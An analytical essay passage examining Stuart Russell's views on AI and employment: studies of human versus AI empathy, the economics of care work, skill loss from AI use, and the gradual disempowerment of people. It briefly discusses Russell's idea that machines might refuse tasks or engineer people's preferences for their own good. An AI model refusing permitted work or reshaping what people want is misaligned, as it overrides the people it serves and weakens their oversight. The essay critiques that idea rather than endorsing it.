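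*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between a person and ChatGPT and received a reply from whichever they had chosen. On average they chose the person 57–62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic. The gap in ratings was over 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in two of the studies, but only about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies that earlier work had selected for quality or collected from crisis responders. The smaller gap gives some support to Russell's hope that people could get better at interpersonal work.

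In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference. Across three studies with 1,951 participants, 63–76% would rather tell an AI than a human stranger about a recent emotional experience. Participants generally expected a person to be more supportive but also more judgmental. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or another participant, regardless of their preference. Participants rated AI clearly above human listeners only if they had chosen to talk to an AI.

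Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues emphasise that contact with AI draws people towards it, and their 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users, carried out with OpenAI, found this shift when the daily conversations were personal. But in the five-minute experiments, talking to a person seems to have changed more people's preferences. Judging by the group sizes, about 62% of the participants who got a human listener had originally asked for AI, so the share preferring AI fell by roughly 17 percentage points. Among those who got an AI, it rose only from about 68% to 70%.

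Buyers of products may not care whether a person made them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market of more than 1,600 computer games. People, including 180 who worked in creative industries, designed some of the games with an AI coding agent, and AI designed others alone. In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game and 37 cents to play a person's. Across the studies, AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers weren't told who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they were, which was not a detectable difference. But the buyers never met the designers, so this is worse news for people who hope to sell their creations than for therapists or carers.

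The experiments on empathy used brief written exchanges with strangers, which suit chatbots well. They did not compare chatbots with old friends or long-term therapists, and they did not measure whether anyone's life improved. Participants also did not have to pay for the replies. In the economy Russell describes, people would have to charge enough to live on while competing with machines that cost almost nothing. Human help that is chosen 58% of the time when both kinds are free could be chosen far less often when it costs $80 an hour.

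### Why care pays badly

Russell's figures for the babysitter and the surgeon are rough, but they suggest another explanation for the difference in pay. If a surgeon takes two hours to mend a leg, the operation costs $10,000 at Russell's rate. Childcare for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $5 an hour also costs $10,000, but it takes a thousand times as many hours. Training could make those hours more valuable, but the child would still need as many of them, so parents or taxpayers would have to pay for any increase in the carer's wages.

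William Baumol's "cost disease" explains why such services become more expensive. Better machines let a factory worker produce more each year, so the factory can afford to raise wages. But a string quartet still needs four players, and a carer can safely watch only a few toddlers. Employers in these services must raise pay anyway or lose staff to better-paying industries, so their prices rise.

The cost disease raises prices for customers, but it also raises carers' wages, because nurseries have to compete with factories and offices for staff. If factories and offices no longer needed people, as in the future Russell describes, that competition would end, and millions of displaced workers would be looking for care jobs. Surgeons earn a lot partly because few people can become surgeons, which could not be true of a profession that employed most of the population. Wages could still hold up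 if machine-made goods became cheaper and customers spent most of the savings on one another's services, but that depends on their having incomes to spend.

Lack of knowledge cannot explain all of today's low pay either. Carers earn less than people with similar education and experience in other jobs, a gap sociologists call the *care penalty*. One explanation is that employers treat caring as something women do naturally, or for love. Another is that much of the benefit of good care goes to people who do not pay for it, such as a child's future employers. Better research would not remove either cause. Russell himself says on the podcast that executive coaches earn relatively good money because they serve very rich people and corporations, and he does not suggest that they have more scientific knowledge to draw on than babysitters do.

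### Who would pay?

Suppose that 100 people live on an island where machines produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Ten of them own the machines and receive all of that income, and the other 90 have only interpersonal services to sell. The 90 can tutor and counsel one another all day, but this only moves money around among them. To buy food and housing, they need money from the owners. If the owners spend a share *s* of their income on services, the 90 have an average of

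*s* × $10,000,000 / 90

each to spend on machine-made goods. That is about $5,600 if the owners spend 5% of their income on services, and about $22,200 if they spend 20%. A better therapist might win customers from a worse one, but better training makes the 90 richer as a group only if it persuades the owners to spend more.

Now suppose the island taxes the owners' income at 30% and divides the money equally among all 100 residents. Everyone gets $30,000, so the 90 can buy goods and one another's services even before an owner hires any of them. On this island, interpersonal services need UBI, or something like it, for customers, although the participants in the World Economic Forum's project treated UBI and interpersonal services as rival answers.

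Real economies are less extreme, because many people own some shares through their pensions and very cheap goods would make small incomes go further. But the example still shows a gap in Russell's account of pay. In the book, he says income distribution has been moving in the wrong direction for decades in most countries, then discusses how workers can add more value. Redistribution, which he turned to in the Edinburgh lecture, is the better answer.

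Russell comes close to describing the island without taxes when he discusses the film *Elysium*, in which the hero's parole officer is a machine that won't listen to him. He fears a separation between an elite with human servants and a vast underclass that machines serve and control. He is writing about dignity, but the same division could arise simply because only the rich could afford human attention.

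### What customers and moral rules might protect

After the project, Daniel Susskind argued that people would keep some paid work even if machines could do every task more productively. His reasons are comparative advantage and what he calls preference limits and moral limits. Preference limits arise when customers value how a task is done as well as the result. People still watch human chess players although computers have long been stronger, and a dying patient may want the company of someone who can feel for them. Moral limits arise when people believe a human should make a decision, such as sentencing a criminal, even if a machine would make it better.

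European data protection law already contains a rule of this kind. As Russell noted, it gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. He was unsure how much difference this right would make, because leaving a decision to the machine is often easier and cheaper.

Susskind thinks neither limit is guaranteed to last. Most people would accept a machine as their doctor if it were sufficiently better than a human, and tastes may shift towards machines as people get used to them. Moral limits are firmer, but only for people who would keep a human in charge regardless of the results.

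Even if both limits hold, they protect certain kinds of work without guaranteeing any particular number of jobs. Millions of people can watch the same chess match, so their taste for human players supports only a few professionals. A judge who reviews decisions prepared by a machine may get through many more cases, in which case a court would need fewer judges. Care is more promising because a carer can attend to only a few people at a time, and Russell is right to look there for large numbers of jobs. But Susskind's argument does not show that customers would want, or could afford, enough human care to employ most people.

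## Could people lose the ability to run their own civilisation?

In an economy where people earn their living by tutoring and caring for one another, machines would still run the power grid, the farms and the airlines. Russell warns that relying on machines in this way for a few generations could enfeeble people.

### A trillion years of teaching

Each generation has had to teach the next. Russell estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived and that they have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning, or roughly ten years each. In his interview with the World Economic Forum, he described this as an unbroken chain going back tens of thousands of generations.

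If machines take away the practical reason for this effort and one generation doesn't bother to learn, the next will have no human teachers. Russell thinks that would be very hard to reverse.

Russell's figure of a trillion person-years makes the possible loss sound larger than it is, because most of those years were spent teaching each new generation the same things, such as how to speak, count and grow food. If that teaching stopped, the knowledge at risk would be what living people know. At ten years of learning each for about eight billion people, that is some 80 billion person-years. People might also recover the knowledge more easily than Russell suggests, since a machine that can run a waterworks could presumably teach someone else to do it. But people would have to want to learn, and they might see little reason to while the machine was running the waterworks well.

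### Passengers and parts

Russell uses two stories to illustrate enfeeblement. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", a machine supplies everything people need, and they spend their days on something much like video calls. They understand the Machine less and less, until engineering becomes a ritual. When it begins to fail, nobody can repair it, and the people who depend on it die. In the film *WALL-E*, the machines keep working, but the people, pampered on an automated cruise ship drifting through space, can barely walk.

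Better engineering could prevent Forster's disaster, because general-purpose AI could maintain itself, but it could not prevent the one in *WALL-E*, where the ship does exactly what its passengers want. Objecting to their life requires believing, as Russell does, that people lose something by not running their own affairs, even when machines look after them well. The film is more hopeful than Russell about recovery, since its captain learns about Earth by questioning the ship's computer and then switches off the autopilot.

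Russell thinks people are already becoming parts of systems they don't understand. He describes a worker in an online retailer's warehouse who fills more orders than her predecessors did because robots bring the storage bins to her. But algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. Russell compares technology to a pyramid that raises the people standing on it, and he says this worker is already partly buried in it.

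Airlines handed control to computers in stages. Computers first helped to draw up flight schedules, then assigned crews, booked seats and managed routine maintenance. Later they gave managers live reports to help them deal with disruption, and now the computers reroute planes and rebook passengers themselves. Russell accepts that this is good for airlines and passengers. He worries that staff will end up supplying information and fixing bugs without understanding how the whole system works. As an example of the consequences, he says a computer fault on 3 April 2018 cancelled or significantly delayed 15,000 flights in Europe.

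That fault is good evidence of dependence but weak evidence of lost understanding, because staff might know exactly how to reschedule a flight and still be unable to reschedule thousands by hand. The warehouse worker's predecessors probably didn't understand their employer's logistics either, but their managers did. The airline example is worrying because the managers are also losing their understanding of the system.

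### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Russell calls enfeeblement a tragedy of the commons, in which each person makes a sensible choice and everyone ends up worse off. Years of hard study may seem pointless to any one person if machines already have the skill, but if everyone skips that study, humanity loses its autonomy.

Suppose the 1,000 residents of a town are each deciding whether to learn to run its services. Studying takes time and effort that each resident values at $100,000. Each person who studies makes the town a little less dependent on machines, which is worth $500 to every resident. Someone who studies gives up $100,000 and gets back $500, so it makes sense for each resident not to study. But if all 1,000 study, each gives up $100,000 and receives 1,000 × $500 = $500,000, which leaves them $400,000 better off than if nobody studied.

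Anyone whose skill brings them more than $99,500 in pay or enjoyment faces no dilemma, because they will study regardless of what their neighbours do. Pay has been a large part of why people train. General-purpose AI would remove much of that incentive, leaving those who study for pleasure or status.

The town may not need 1,000 engineers either. If 50 could provide the whole benefit, the town could pay them $100,000 each from a tax of $5,000 per resident, much as countries pay for armies. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, but they eat well because a few others can. The other 950 residents would depend on the 50 engineers and have less autonomy than Russell wants, but people would still be in charge.

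Maintaining a supply of experts could be harder than paying for them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices learn practical skills by working beside experts. In this model, automating entry-level work raises output at first, but it can slow later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts, even if the number of employed novices stays the same.

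Some evidence suggests that the most able people can use AI without slowing their own improvement. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive-programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of two elite international contests. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the difference.

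*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a very similar worry mathematically. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI supplies the answer about the patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and the contribution to general knowledge is lost. The doctor doesn't take that loss into account, because nearly all the benefit would have gone to other people.

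Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version. If *G* is the stock of shared knowledge, δ the fraction that fades each year, *e* people's average effort and λ the knowledge each unit of effort adds, then

next year's *G* = (1 − δ)*G* + λ*e*

The stock of general knowledge settles where losses equal additions, at *G* = λ*e*/δ. If 5% fades each year (δ = 0.05) and effort adds four units (λ*e* = 4), the stock settles at 80. If people halve their effort, it falls to 40. Because general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, a smaller stock may lead people to cut their effort again. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can eventually vanish, but only if people cut their effort sharply and AI's advice is accurate enough.

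The AI in the paper relies on knowledge that people produce. The paper also considers AI that generates its own knowledge, and gets similar results as long as this AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort. Russell's general-purpose AI might be a perfect substitute. Knowledge would then survive in the machines even if people lost it, as it does in *WALL-E*.

Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort, although the whole result depends on it. Professional norms or curiosity might keep people learning. They cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers may have stopped working problems out together, or moved the same discussions somewhere private. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model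 also leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. These omissions matter because a minority who love teaching could preserve a skill for everyone else.

### What happens to people's skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.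 The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in who came for examination could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between this group's first and last rates. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect on less experienced doctors.

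Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after AI is removed. That is encouraging for hospitals, but less so for the future Russell describes, in which nobody removes the machines.

AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. This half scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin did the research through a programme at Anthropic, whose products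 write code.

The four participants who handed all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, participants chose their own methods, and the session lasted about an hour, so the trial is weak evidence of what months of AI use would do. It does suggest that people learn partly by struggling with errors. The median programmer in the group without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the group that had it.

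*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a much larger experiment in Turkish schools, which had a similar result. In it, 839 high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version instructed to act as a tutor, or without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam taken unaided, enough to move an average student down to about the 42nd percentile. Students with the tutor version scored only 0.01 standard deviations lower.

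Teachers can use AI to improve learning, as well as keep it from doing harm. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The LearnLM team at Google and Eedi (2025) found in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that 165 students in five British secondary schools did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved about three-quarters with almost no changes.

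AI can therefore make learning both easier and less necessary, and much depends on which kind of help people choose. A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is discouraging because people used AI help more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

Even solid findings about individuals would not show what happens to a civilisation. Every surgeon could stay as good as before while surgery died out as a human skill, because nobody trained to replace those who retired. Or most people could lose a skill that a well-trained minority kept. Researchers also lack the data to follow learning across a whole society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that records of how people use AI cover millions of interactions but not what anyone learned, while experiments that measure learning have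 had at most about a thousand participants. To test Russell's fear, researchers would need to track how many people enter each profession and whether staff can still run essential systems when the computers fail.

### Changing what people want

Russell expects well-designed machines to recognise the danger. They might refuse to do some things for people, as a parent lets a child tie their own shoelaces. But he fears that people, being "myopic" and "lazy", would overrule them. He therefore looks for a cultural movement to make people value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence. He compares this movement to ancient Sparta's military ethos. He admits that it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale", and that people might need superintelligent machines to help with it.

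The proposal is strange coming from Russell, whose first principle for safe AI is that machines should have no objective except satisfying human preferences, by which he means how people rank all possible futures. In the World Economic Forum interview, he warned that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them, and said that social media algorithms already change what their users want. A machine that helped to make people more Spartan would also be changing their preferences, though for a better cause.

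Russell's commons argument suggests a solution. The residents of the imaginary town already prefer the future in which they all study, but they skip studying because one person's effort makes so little difference. They need an arrangement that gets everyone to study, such as compulsory schooling, and a machine that helped them keep to it would serve their existing preferences. But Russell also wants machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and a machine that observed the residents skipping their studies might wrongly infer that they didn't care about studying.

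Preference engineering would be necessary only if people understood the choice and still wanted to be passengers. In that case, they would not see the result as a tragedy, and Russell would be asking machines to help override what people want. Many people probably want both to be capable in ten years and to take it easy this afternoon. Russell concedes that moral philosophy has no good answer to whether a machine should serve the present person or the future one. He can say that university usually changes people for the better and cults change them for the worse, but he has no general rule for telling such cases apart.

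A remedy drawn from the model by Acemoglu and colleagues would restrict AI without changing people's preferences. The MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (AI that gives advice tailored to a person's situation or acts on it) while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a hospital telling patients that it had made their diagnoses less accurate for the sake of future medicine. They would rather improve how people pool and check what they know, which always makes people better off in the model.

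Russell doubts that people will end up as the machines' children, partly because children cannot switch off their parents. But enfeeblement would make the off switch he is counting on less of a safeguard, because a society that had forgotten how to run its power grid could not safely switch off the machine that ran it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses more on whether people are needed than on what they can do. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. People can use that dependence to bargain, for example by going on strike. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if no machine ever disobeys its owner. Competition adds to the pressure, because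 a firm that keeps people involved may lose to one that doesn't.

Even if Russell's cultural movement left every citizen able to run an airline, airlines would have no reason to employ them if machines did the job better for less. People who knew nothing about aviation could still keep a good deal of influence if they owned shares in the airlines and their votes decided who governed. Skilled citizens would be better at noticing when an institution had stopped serving them, but they would need some power over it to change its course. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and most of it can't be tested yet. If they are right, a fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages could be an earlier warning than a fall in exam results.
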